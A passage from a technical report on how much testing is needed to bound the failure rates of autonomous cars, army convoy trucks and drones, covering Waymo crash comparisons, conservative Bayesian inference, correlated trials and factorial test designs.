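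Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes even longer if they are only a little safer. If λ₀ is the human death rate and λ is the cars' rate, the distance needed is

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ))²

The 1.645 sets the confidence at 95%, and the 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. For cars with a death rate 20% below that of human drivers, n is 11 billion miles. Human drivers would have about 124 deaths over that distance, and the cars about 99. Over a much shorter distance, the gap could easily be due to chance. Leaving out the 0.842 cuts the distance to 5 billion miles, but the test would then miss the improvement half the time. Detecting a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

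Injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, so they need fewer miles:

| What the fleet must demonstrate | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than human, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below human, 80% chance of detection | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

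Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety". They regarded even these distances as best cases, because the calculation treats the human fatality rate as known and fixed. That rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and was about 1.2 in 2024.

Their conclusion is weaker for cars that are much safer than human drivers, because a large difference takes fewer miles to detect. If the cars' death rate were 80% below the human rate, a test of about 580 million miles that allowed at most two deaths would pass them 87% of the time. It would pass cars no safer than humans only 5% of the time. A hundred cars would still need 26 years to drive that far, but fleets are now larger.

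### The largest road fleet

Google's self-driving cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015. The project became the robotaxi company Waymo, whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that Waymo adds about 50 million miles a quarter, so the total probably passed RAND's 275 million in July.

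*Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports that a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell into the road and died after an oncoming car hit them. The human death rate includes crashes that were not the driver's fault, so this death counts. With one death, the distance needed to show a death rate no higher than the human one rises from 275 million miles to about 435 million. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives a Bayesian version of this adjustment.

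The national rate is also a poor comparison for a fleet that drives mostly on city streets. Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven enough to detect a difference in deaths in the areas where it operates, and it reports deaths only as part of broader outcomes. For those it compares its cars with human drivers covering the same distance in the same places. The counts below follow from the differences and percentages it publishes:

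| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |

Waymo has had only three serious crashes, so the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 0.03 per million miles, compared with a rate of 0.21 for human drivers. Waymo has driven enough miles to show that it has lower rates of serious crashes, airbag deployments and injuries than human drivers, but not enough to show this for deaths alone. These results apply to ordinary streets in five urban areas, none of which gets much snow. The comparison excludes freeways because Waymo has driven too few miles on them.

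The human benchmark requires some judgement. Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for unreported crashes, assuming that police learn of only 68% of injury crashes. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. The human and fleet rates must also count crashes the same way. RAND's figure of 190 crashes per 100 million miles counts each crash once, whereas a fleet counts each of its own cars that crashes. An average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so a fleet of average drivers would appear to crash nearly twice as often as the RAND benchmark.

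Waymo's researchers have published two comparisons of its cars with human drivers in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the cars had 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles, and over 56.7 million miles the largest reduction was in collisions at intersections.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund, did its own analysis of crashes from 2021 to 2024. It judged only 22% of 736 crashes serious enough for a person to report to the police, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because other companies do not publish their driverless mileage. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. They had 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix,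 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to an engineers' mailing list, objects to relying on miles driven before a software update, much as Daniels and Tudor object to relying on old test hours. Waymo still pools its miles across releases because splitting them would leave fewer crashes to compare.

How long it takes to check a new release depends on the outcome being measured. At 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo's fleet drives about 3.8 million miles a week. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 14 injury crashes and Waymo's cars two or three, so one week is enough to check that a new release has fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The same check would take about a month for serious crashes, even if none happened. For deaths it would take 16 months, by which time engineers would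 almost certainly have replaced the release.

### Army trucks

The best-documented autonomous miles in the US Army come from leader-follower convoys, in which soldiers drive the first vehicle and uncrewed trucks follow. The Army's *The Future is now at JRTC* describes the goal as three soldiers in one vehicle leading nine loaded cargo trucks.

The reported mileage totals are small. CleanTechnica's *Lockheed Martin's Autonomous Mobility Applique System Logged Over 55,000 Testing Miles* (2017) covers an Army experiment in Texas and Missouri with kits that make ordinary trucks semi-autonomous. Army Times' *Robot truck convoys* (2021) reports at least 2,000 uncrewed miles at Fort Polk, Louisiana, with soldiers riding along. *Army Sees Progress with Leader-Follower Vehicle Technology*, on the website of Forterra, which makes such systems, reports more than 3,000 miles in a set of trials called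 Project Convergence.

Off-road research vehicles have driven even fewer miles. In 2004 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) offered a prize for crossing 150 miles of the Mojave desert, and the best vehicle covered seven, according to Popular Science's *Army Tests Self-Driving Supply Trucks*. Five teams finished the following year. Five failure-free runs of 150 miles would put the failure rate below one per 250 miles at 95% confidence, but this calculation excludes the teams that did not finish.

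The three truck totals add up to about 60,000 miles. If they had all come from one system with no failures, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be one per 20,000 miles, but they came from several systems. Breaking Defense reports that the Army is now winding down its own convoy software in favour of commercial products. OEM Off-Highway's *The Rise of Autonomous Convoy Vehicles* names Carnegie Robotics and Forterra as the companies chosen in 2025 to continue prototyping. The new trucks start with a much shorter record than the older ones.

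Truck miles can also overstate exposure. Nine trucks that follow a leader for 100 miles produce 900 truck miles, but they share a road, weather and a lead driver. A lost radio link could stop all nine at once, and the exposure to such common-cause failures is 100 miles.

Public figures for these trials are mostly distances driven. Figures for how often soldiers took control from the software are hard to find, so outsiders cannot calculate the miles between interventions, the usual measure for vehicles still in testing.

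A future programme could drive much further. Suppose an army tests 20 vehicles, each covering 50 miles a day, every day of the year. That is 365,000 miles a year. The table gives the time the fleet would need to demonstrate various failure rates at 95% confidence, assuming no failures and no changes to the software:

| Failure rate to demonstrate | Failure-free miles | Time for 20 vehicles |
|---|---|---|
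| 1 in 1,000 miles | 3,000 | 3 days |
| 1 in 10,000 miles | 30,000 | 1 month |
| 1 in 100,000 miles | 300,000 | 10 months |
| Human rate of reported crashes | 1.6 million | 4.3 years |
| Human rate of reported injuries | 3.9 million | 10.7 years |
| Human rate of deaths | 275 million | about 750 years |

An army may not need to demonstrate a death rate as low as the one in the last row. If it drives 1,000 trucks 5,000 miles each per year for 20 years, they will cover 100 million miles. At the human death rate the trucks would kill about one person, and at ten times that rate about 11. Some commanders might accept the higher rate to keep drivers away from roadside bombs, but showing that the trucks meet it would still take the test fleet 75 years.

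### Interpreting military miles

Kalra and Paddock took their human benchmark from national crash and mileage statistics. No such statistics exist for most military failures, such as a truck leaving a lane that engineers have cleared of mines, losing sight of the vehicle ahead or ignoring a soldier's hand signal. Testers can count these events and bound their rate, but they usually cannot tell whether soldiers driving the same truck would fail less often.

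Safety drivers make the record even harder to interpret, because their job is to prevent the outcomes that testers want to count. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that autonomous cars in San Francisco with a safety driver on board crashed about as often as human drivers, but this result measures the car and the safety driver together. If a safety driver prevents 95% of the collisions that the software would otherwise cause, 55,000 supervised miles without a collision support the same bound on the software's collision rate as 2,750 unsupervised miles. Testers rarely know this percentage, so they cannot make the correction with any confidence.

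Easy miles lower the overall failure rate and can hide a high rate in hard conditions, as clear-air flights did for the drone that failed in dust. The same problem arises on civilian roads. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* examined a manufacturer's claim that its more automated cars crashed 43% less often than its less automated ones. The difference fell to 10% after the analysis adjusted for different amounts of freeway driving.

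*High resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks* estimates that the risk of a fatal crash is 6.2 times higher on weekend nights than on weekdays during the day, and 2.3 times higher on surface streets than on freeways. Waymo can adjust for some of these differences because it knows how often human drivers crash in each part of a city. An army would need to know how often human drivers crash on every kind of terrain.

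Combat has no peacetime equivalent. Breaking Defense traces the Army's interest in autonomous convoys to roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan, and no test range can include people who are trying to kill the crew. Combat can also change what counts as a failure. A truck that stops when its sensor data is unclear has behaved safely in a peacetime trial, but in an ambush the same stop could block the road and trap the vehicles behind it. Testers can stage ambushes, but they have to guess the enemy's tactics, and a real enemy will look for tactics they did not guess.

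### Interventions and near misses

Since serious failures are too rare to count, testers often count something more frequent, such as interventions, near misses or minor bumps. The idea is to multiply the rate of the lesser event by the probability that one turns into the serious event:

rate of serious failures = rate of lesser events × probability that a lesser event becomes serious

The probability that an intervention would otherwise have been fatal is hard to estimate from the same test. Suppose trucks drive 55,000 miles and soldiers intervene 110 times, or once every 500 miles. Reviewers find that no one would have died without any of the 110 interventions. The rule of three then bounds the probability that an intervention would otherwise have been fatal at 3/110. Multiplying by the intervention rate of 1/500 per mile gives 3/55,000 per mile, the same bound that the rule gives from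 the miles alone. Stand-in events such as interventions improve on that bound only if the probability of a serious outcome comes from other evidence.

Human crash data are the obvious source for the ratio of injury crashes to serious ones, and Waymo's record can be used to test how well that ratio carries over to autonomous vehicles. Human drivers in Waymo's benchmark have about 18 injury crashes for every serious one. At that ratio, Waymo's 183 injury crashes would include about ten serious ones, but there were three. If the human ratio applied to Waymo, the chance of three or fewer serious crashes would be less than 1%.

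The likely reason is that Waymo's remaining crashes differ in type from those of human drivers. Rear-end collisions make up 88 of its 183 injury crashes, compared with 169 of the 1,024 expected with human drivers. *High resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks* lists pedestrian, intersection and single-vehicle collisions as the most prominent fatal types on surface streets, and Waymo has cut injury crashes of those types by 93% to 97%. The prediction overstated the danger here, but it would understate the danger of a truck that hardly ever bumps into anything but occasionally fails to see a person lying in long grass.

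Interventions are a worse stand-in than crashes because they depend on the safety driver. A nervous driver takes over more often, and telling drivers to wait longer can increase the miles between interventions without any change to the software. Developers can reduce this problem by simulating what would have happened if the driver had not taken over. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) did so for 6.1 million miles, mostly with safety drivers. That distance was enough to detect moderate to large differences in the rate of low-severity collisions. Detecting differences in the rate of severe collisions takes more miles, and the simulated collisions depend on assumptions about how other road users would have reacted.

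Lesser events are much more useful for finding faults and comparing software versions, where the multiplying factor matters less. Engineers also don't have to wait for a crash to fix a fault. In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to fix how its cars handle construction sites, although federal data showed no construction-site crashes in Phoenix, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*.

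An event is most convincing as a stand-in for a rare failure when the same fault causes both. For convoy trucks, passing too close to people on foot is a reasonable stand-in for hitting them, since late detection can cause either. Counts of close passes don't help estimate the chance that a truck will follow a decoy off its route, because it might do so without a near miss.

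## Combining test results with prior knowledge

The calculations so far assume no knowledge of a new system before its first trial, but engineers usually have some. They may have flown an earlier version, built similar systems or proved that the most important code is correct. Bayesian inference combines such knowledge with test results, and can cut the number of trials needed by more than two-thirds. When a test produces no failures, though, the estimated failure rate can depend more on the assessor's starting beliefs than on the test.

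### Updating a belief

The assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate. After the test, the assessor multiplies each probability by the chance that a system with that failure rate would have produced the observed results, then rescales the products to add up to 100%, which gives the posterior.

Suppose a drone attacks the wrong target either once in 1,000 flights or once in 100, and the assessor thinks the two rates equally likely. The drone then completes 200 flights without a failure:

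| Possible failure rate | Prior | Chance of 200 clean flights | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 82% | 0.41 | 86% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 13% | 0.07 | 14% |

An assessor who began with a probability of only 10% for the lower rate would end at 40% after the same flights.

The posterior gives the probability that the drone has a low failure rate. Commanders want to know this probability, and a classical confidence bound does not provide it. Computing the posterior requires a prior, which someone has to state and defend.

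### An even chance of running as long again

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out what a failure-free run shows to someone who starts with almost no opinion. Suppose a system fails at an unknown constant rate of λ per hour and has run for t₀ hours without failing. The assessor starts with a flat prior, which treats every value of λ as equally likely. The chance of a clean run of t₀ hours is e^(−λt₀), so after rescaling, the posterior is t₀e^(−λt₀). The chance of a further t hours without failure is e^(−λt), and averaging that over the posterior gives

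∫ t₀ e^(−λt₀) × e^(−λt) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

with the integral running over all values of λ from zero upwards. When t equals t₀, the answer is one half. A system that has run for t₀ hours without failure has an even chance of running for another t₀.

By this formula, an engine that has completed the Navy's 720-hour run has a 50% chance of running for another 30 days without failure, a 33% chance of another 60 days and a 9% chance of another 300 days. A 50% chance of running for another billion hours would require a billion hours of testing without failure.

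Littlewood and Strigini admit that the flat prior is unrealistic. They chose it because, when there are no failures, a more common way of representing ignorance gives a posterior whose total probability cannot be scaled to 100%. They also note that Bayesian and classical answers generally agree to within a factor of ten unless the assessor starts with very strong beliefs.

### When the prior decides the answer

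When a test produces many failures, the data usually outweigh the prior, but a test with no failures rules out only high failure rates. A drone that fails once in 100,000 flights and one that fails once in a million would both almost certainly complete 200 flights without failing, so that result would leave the assessor's belief about the relative probability of the two rates almost unchanged.

Littlewood and Strigini show how much the conclusion can depend on the prior. Suppose the requirement is an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, and the system has run for 1,000 hours without failing. They looked for priors that would let an assessor conclude from this test that the system met the requirement. Before the test, an assessor with one such prior would already have given the system a 45.8% chance of running for a million hours, and an assessor with another would have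 given it 49.9%. The test added only 4.2 percentage points in the first case and 0.1 in the second.

Priors with the same average can also lead to different conclusions. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, compare three assessors who all expect an average failure rate of 1 in 10,000. Because their priors have different shapes, they start with probabilities of about 60%, 63% and 83% that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. After 10,000 independent trials without a failure, those probabilities would be 80%, 86% and 98%. If the requirement were 95%, only the third assessor would accept the system, and the test results could not show who was right.

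Using a uniform prior to represent ignorance does not solve the problem. This prior treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, so it looks very cautious, with an expected failure probability of one half before testing. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, call this caution deceptive. The prior puts nearly all its weight on very unreliable systems, which a few failure-free trials rule out, and little on systems slightly worse than the requirement, which are the hardest to rule out.

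### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bishop and colleagues introduced conservative Bayesian inference in 2011 to avoid inventing a full prior. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as being 90% sure that the failure probability is at most 1 in 10,000. Many priors fit that statement, and the assessor uses the one that gives the most pessimistic result after the test.

Let c be the assessor's confidence that the failure probability is at most e, and let b be the higher failure probability that the assessor wants to rule out. The system then completes n independent trials without a failure. The worst prior has two parts:

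- The share c must lie somewhere between 0 and e. The worst place for it is exactly e, where a clean run is least likely, so the test does the least to support it.
- The share 1 − c lies somewhere above e. Any of it between e and b would count in the system's favour, so the worst prior puts none there. Far above b, a clean run would quickly rule it out. The worst place is therefore just above b.

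Updating this two-point prior in the same way as the drone example gives the lowest possible probability that the failure rate is at most b:

P = c(1 − e)ⁿ / [c(1 − e)ⁿ + (1 − c)(1 − b)ⁿ]

For P to reach 95%, the first term has to be 19 times the second, which gives the number of trials:

n = ln(19(1 − c)/c) / ln((1 − e)/(1 − b))

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) uses e = 0.0001 and b = 0.001 for vehicles with modest requirements, such as robots that inspect offshore rigs. The table gives the number of clean trials needed for those values. The classical test needs 2,995 clean trials.

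| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 | Clean trials needed for 95% probability that it is at most 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 70% | 2,329 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

The prior saves trials only if the assessor is at least 56% sure before testing. Below that, the conservative method requires more trials than the classical test, because it counts the assessor's doubts against the system.

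Prior belief also saves fewer trials when the upper limit the assessor believes in is closer to the target. If the assessor is 90% sure that the failure rate is below 1 in 2,000, rather than 1 in 10,000, the requirement rises from 830 trials to 1,494. No number of failure-free trials can support a bound below e, because the assessor has stated no belief about lower rates.

The formula can also be solved for the prior confidence needed to reach a target, which is more useful to a programme with a fixed budget. If the programme can afford only 300 trials, the assessor must start with about 93.5% confidence to finish at 95%. With 100 trials, the assessor must start at about 94.6%. Testing on that scale adds very little support to the claim, so reviewers should spend their time on the evidence for the prior.

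After one failure, the worst case puts the share c at the lowest failure rate the assessor considers possible, instead of at e, because a nearly perfect system would be very unlikely to fail. If the assessor sets that floor at 1 in a million and starts 90% sure, one failure raises the requirement from 830 trials to about 7,660, compared with about 4,740 for the classical test with one failure. If the assessor allows a rate of zero, one failure reduces the conservative probability to zero, and no further testing can raise it.

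The worst prior also depends on which quantity the assessor wants to estimate. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* shows that the worst prior for the probability of meeting a bound gives optimistic answers about the expected failure rate, and vice versa. An assessor who needs both figures has to do a separate calculation for each.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends the method to predict whether a system will complete a given number of future trials, even if it has already failed during testing. The assessor can assign probabilities to several ranges of failure rate instead of only one. In the paper's main example, the goal is a 99% chance of completing the next 46 trials. A uniform prior requires 4,602 failure-free trials, while the conservative method, using only three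 ranges taken from that prior, requires 46,861. If one trial fails, the requirements rise to 9,229 and 52,320. The conservative answer approaches the ordinary Bayesian one as the assessor adds more ranges, so the gap comes from leaving most of the prior unstated.

### Road vehicles

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to RAND's question of how far autonomous cars must drive to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers. They assumed the developer aimed for a death rate 100 times lower than the human one. An assessor who is 90% sure that the developer succeeded needs 69 million miles without a death, and one who is 10% sure needs 476 million, compared with RAND's 275 million.

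The 69 million figure is correct if the assessor is 90% sure, before the cars drive a mile on public roads, that they kill fewer than about one person per nine billion miles. That assumption is far stronger than the claim the driving then supports, that the cars are no worse than human drivers.

The results are less useful once deaths occur. In an example from *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, a fleet that has had 43 deaths needs 6.4 billion miles to show a death rate 20% below the human rate with a uniform prior, and 79 billion with the conservative method. The difference comes from the floor on the death rate, which the paper sets at one death per million billion miles. The assessor's stated belief allows for a good car to be that safe, but such a car would almost never have had 43 deaths. With that many deaths, an ordinary prior is safer to use because the data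 outweigh it.

### Trials that resemble one another

The formula assumes that trials are independent. Salako and Zhao dropped that assumption by adding a second unknown, the probability that one failure is followed immediately by another. Trials are independent if this probability equals the overall failure rate, but failures and successes come in runs if it is higher. At the extreme, every trial has the same outcome as the one before, so a run of any length without failures provides no more evidence than a single successful trial.

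The assessor only needs to decide how much to doubt that the trials are independent. The worst-case prior puts all of that doubt on a system whose failure rate is just above the target and whose trials all have the same outcome. No number of failure-free trials can rule out such a system.

The effect on the drone example is easy to calculate. The assessor is 90% sure that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000, wants to show that it is at most 1 in 1,000, and now allows a 1% chance that trials are positively correlated:

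| Clean trials | Probability that the rate meets the target, trials independent | With a 1% chance of correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 830 | 95.0% | 94.4% |
| 4,400 | 99.8% | 98.1% |
| 20,000 | over 99.9% | 92.4% |
| 50,000 | over 99.9% | 38% |

As failure-free flights accumulate, confidence in the drone rises, peaks and then falls. Even a good drone, with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 flights, has less than a 1% chance of completing 50,000 flights without failing, so a record that clean makes it more likely that something is wrong with the test. The flights may all have been easy in the same way, or the people scoring them may have missed failures.

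*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) gives a more extreme case. After 100,000 clean trials, the 99% bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 21,000 if the trials are independent. If the assessor allows a 0.35% chance that they are positively correlated, the bound rises to 1 in 10. The paper also finds that a few isolated failures can eventually lower the bound, because they show that the trials do not all have the same outcome, but the system then needs many more successes.

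These are worst cases, and an assessor need not treat a long clean record as bad news. Beyond a certain point, testers gain more by ruling out other explanations for a clean record than by adding trials. They can spread the flights over more days and stage a few failures to check that the scoring catches them.

### Software that may have no faults

Confidence falls in the last table because the assessor did not allow for a drone with a failure rate of zero, which is a reasonable possibility for simple software. Strigini and Povyakalo call software fault-free if it has no fault that could cause a safety failure in its intended use. If a program has probability P of being fault-free, its chance of never causing such a failure is at least P, however long it stays in service.

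Clean operation adds to that. Suppose a fleet runs for a year without failure and will be used equally heavily next year. If the software has faults, the worst case is a failure rate high enough to make a failure next year a real possibility, but low enough that a clean first year is still plausible. In that worst case, the chance of another clean year is 83% for P = 0.5 and 97% for P = 0.9. The flat prior gave only 50% in the same situation because it assigned no probability to a failure rate of exactly zero.

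This approach is particularly attractive for military systems because their failure rates change with the operational profile, the mix of conditions in which they are used. Fault-free software remains fault-free when that mix changes, as long as the engineers considered all the conditions in it.

Stating prior knowledge as a probability that the software has no faults also fits what good engineering practice can show. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) argues that finding bugs and proving code correct are evidence that software has no faults, not evidence for a particular failure rate such as 1 in 100,000. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) suggests that this is the best explanation of how airliner certification works. More checks make the certifiers more confident that the software is fault-free,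 and flight tests guard against the possibility that it is not. Flight tests cannot cover a fleet's whole life, so evidence from early service has to justify later service.

The argument no longer holds after a single failure, because the probability that the system is fault-free drops to zero. Strigini and Povyakalo see this as a strength, because engineers who find a design fault in a supposedly perfect system normally withdraw it and start again.

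It could apply to the code that checks a drone's position against the edge of its permitted area, but it does not apply to a neural network that recognises targets, which will certainly make some mistakes.

### Where a prior could come from

The worked examples of conservative inference come mainly from reactors and road vehicles. A military assessor who wants to claim 90% confidence before testing has three main sources of evidence.

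The most direct source of prior knowledge is the record of similar systems. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a developer has built n products by the same method and all of them met the requirement, an assessor who began with no opinion should expect the next to meet it with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 90% takes eight successes. But the assessor also has to know that all eight products met the requirement. Showing by testing that one product fails less than once in 10,000 trials takes almost 30,000 trials without a failure, so eight products would take almost 240,000. Long service might supply that much use, but few armies have fielded eight similar autonomous weapon systems.

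Similarity is also hard to judge. Littlewood and Strigini ask whether building software that lands an aircraft is similar to building software that flies it by wire, and note that no accepted measure of similarity exists. A drone that identifies tanks in a desert and one that identifies ships at sea can fail in largely different ways, though their developer may consider them similar.

Design quality is easier to document but harder to convert into a number. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that engineers who used IEC 61508, a leading industrial safety standard, still disagreed about what following it proved. Rushby and colleagues proposed asking certifiers to estimate how many of 100 systems that passed a given set of checks would ever fail because of the flaws those checks look for, and comparing the estimates with service records.

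Expert opinion on its own is weak evidence. Strigini and Povyakalo note that people estimate probabilities well when they quickly learn whether they were right, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. Experts on critical software see few products and rarely learn the true failure rate of the good ones.

A military programme's most likely source of prior knowledge is earlier versions of the same system. In mechanical engineering, engineers can reasonably trust a small change to a proven design because they can test the changed part and know how it affects the rest. Littlewood and Strigini doubt that this applies to complex software. In some large systems, fixes eventually become as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

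### When a neural network changes

The objection is stronger for neural networks. Retraining can change very many internal values at once, so a network retrained to see better in dust may also behave differently in clear air. There may be no unchanged part whose test record still counts. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* similarly argues that a run of improving versions does not show that the latest is better, and that a forecast based on the trend will not reveal a bad update until the system fails. On this view, the earlier network's test results do not count for the new one, and Daniels and Tudor's rule of restarting the count applies.

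The same paper offers a way between inheriting everything and inheriting nothing. The assessor states how confident they are that the new version is no worse than the old one, and again takes the worst prior that fits. Suppose the old drone software passed its 830 clean trials, starting from 90% confidence. The table shows how many further clean trials the retrained version needs to meet the same target:

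| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further clean trials |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 242 |
| 90% | 1,455 |
| 80% | 2,190 |

An assessor who is 90% sure that retraining did no harm needs more trials of the new version than of the old one. This is because the assessor had direct evidence about the old version's failure rate, but has only a belief about how the new version compares with it. In the worst case, the old version was nearly perfect and the new one's failure rate is just above the target. A longer failure-free record for the old version makes that case more likely. If the old version completed 830 failure-free trials, the new one needs 1,455 at 90% confidence, but if the old version had completed 10,000, the new one would need about 2,070. According to the paper, ignoring the old record may be unwise, but comparing the results with and without it is informative.

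The 99% figure would be hard to defend, because the rule for similar products would require 98 earlier retrainings in a row that did no harm. Testers could check whether a retraining did harm for common errors, such as missed targets, but not for wrong-target attacks if neither version has ever made one.

Another reply is to base the prior on a part of the system that retraining does not change. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* suggests a simple safety subsystem with no learned parts, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. This is a good answer for a drone that must stay inside a boundary, because the position check is the same code before and after retraining. But the check's success rate can still change, because a retrained network may approach the boundary faster, more often, or in ways the engineers did not test.

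The reply is much weaker for wrong-target attacks. A simple check can forbid firing at certain places or at anything that transmits a friendly identification code, but it cannot distinguish a civilian truck from a military one. That judgement depends on the network, and after retraining, an assessor would struggle to justify even 56% prior confidence, the level at which a prior begins to reduce the number of trials needed.

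## Tests designed to cover many operating conditions

An autonomous system will meet far more conditions than its testers can try, and repeating one test shows little beyond how much results vary under a single set of conditions. Testers therefore spread their trials across conditions, using designs developed by statisticians and software engineers. These designs are good at finding faults and comparing conditions, but a series of trials with no failures can support a much weaker bound on the failure rate than one would expect from the number of trials.

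### How fast conditions multiply

If testers describe a drone's missions with 15 factors, such as light, wind, terrain and jamming, and give each factor four settings, there are 4^15, or about 1.07 billion, combinations. With 20 factors, there are about 1.1 trillion. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems gives a similar range, "billions to trillions of combinations". It lists ten weather factors alone, from temperature to sun angle, which would make more than a million combinations at four settings each.

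The 412th Test Wing at Edwards Air Force Base flies just over 1,900 test missions a year, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the Department of the Air Force. If each mission tested one combination of operating conditions, the wing would need about 565,000 years to test 1.07 billion combinations.

The state space is larger still because it includes the machine's internal states. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018) also counts the contents of the machine's memory, its mission and the actions open to it. The paper, from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit research body that works for the Pentagon, concludes that nobody could test even a representative sample. It makes an exception for simple functions such as anti-lock brakes, which compare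 an easily understood sensor reading with a threshold.

A large number of possible combinations of operating conditions doesn't by itself prevent testers from bounding the failure rate. If they could draw 300 missions at random from future use and the drone completed them all without failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate would be about 1% per mission, whether there were a hundred possible combinations or a trillion. Opinion pollsters rely on the same fact when they use samples of similar size for small and large countries.

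Sparrow and colleagues also raise the harder problem that nobody knows the probabilities needed to draw the sample, even without an enemy. Testers would need a list of future missions and how often each would occur. They would also have to create whatever conditions were drawn, including fog on a clear day.

### Factorial and space-filling designs

In a factorial experiment, testers run every combination of the settings of a few factors. Testing how light, wind and trees affect a drone's navigation error, with two settings for each, takes eight runs. Four are by day and four by night, so comparing their average errors shows the effect of light, and the same eight runs also show the effects of wind and trees. Changing one factor at a time from a baseline would take 16 runs for the same precision, and it would not show whether a drone that copes with wind and trees separately fails when it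 faces both.

Testing every combination of 15 factors with two settings each would take 32,768 runs, so testers run a chosen fraction of them. Sixteen runs can be enough to estimate the separate effects of all 15 factors, provided the factors don't interact. If they do, the analysis will attribute the combined effect of two factors to a third.

The National Research Council's *Improving Operational Test Planning and Design* (1998) discusses a problem named after Henry Dubin, then technical director of the Army's operational test command. Dubin asked how to learn about many scenarios from fewer tests than there are scenarios. The panel answered that testers have to fit a statistical model that assumes the scenarios have something in common.

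Its example was a missile fired eight times, once at each of four ranges with smoke or other obscurants and once at each without them. If testers assume nothing about how these conditions affect the miss distance, they must estimate the average for each scenario from one firing, with variance σ². If they assume that range and obscurants have separate effects that add up, the variance falls to 0.625σ². If they also assume that the miss distance increases linearly with range, it falls to 0.475σ² at the nearest and farthest ranges and 0.275σ² at the two in between. Cutting the variance by about half lets testers reach the same precision with about half the firings.

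The saving comes entirely from the assumptions. The panel pointed out that the straight line must break down at very short or very long range. Even so, a missile's behaviour at 2.5 miles is probably between its behaviour at two and at three. There is less reason to assume this about a neural network because, according to the guidebook, machine-learning components may have no underlying physics that predicts their outputs consistently. A classifier that recognises trucks at noon and at dusk could fail in the afternoon, when long shadows change the trucks' outlines.

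These methods also need an outcome that varies from test to test. Miss distance varies on every firing, so eight firings give eight useful measurements. If the failure is an attack on the wrong target and none occurs, the result is eight zeros, which are consistent with a failure rate of either one in 100 or one in a million.

Space-filling designs suit factors that vary continuously, such as speed, height and brightness. In a Latin hypercube, the best-known type, testers planning 20 runs divide the range of each factor into 20 slices and place exactly one run in each slice. The runs then cover the whole range of every factor, but not all the combinations of factors. If testers split the range of each of 15 factors in half, they get 32,768 regions, and 1,000 runs can reach at most about 3% of them.

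Testers can also work in stages. They might run a small screening test to find which factors matter, then put most of the remaining trials where performance changes fastest. The guidebook recommends this approach. The panel thought the Pentagon used it too little, but accepted that it can be hard to analyse results quickly and reschedule soldiers and ranges.

The panel found no evidence of a methodical approach to test planning in the programmes it examined, and some designs were clearly out of date. Pentagon regulations now require systematic test-design techniques, and the Air Force Institute of Technology has a centre that helps programmes use them. The guidebook lists test adequacy and coverage as the most important problem these techniques address. Sparrow and colleagues at IDA, however, argue that designed experiments cannot guarantee adequate coverage of an autonomous system's state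 space. Their caution seems right for rare failures, while the guidebook's advice is good for anything that varies measurably from one trial to the next.

### Covering arrays

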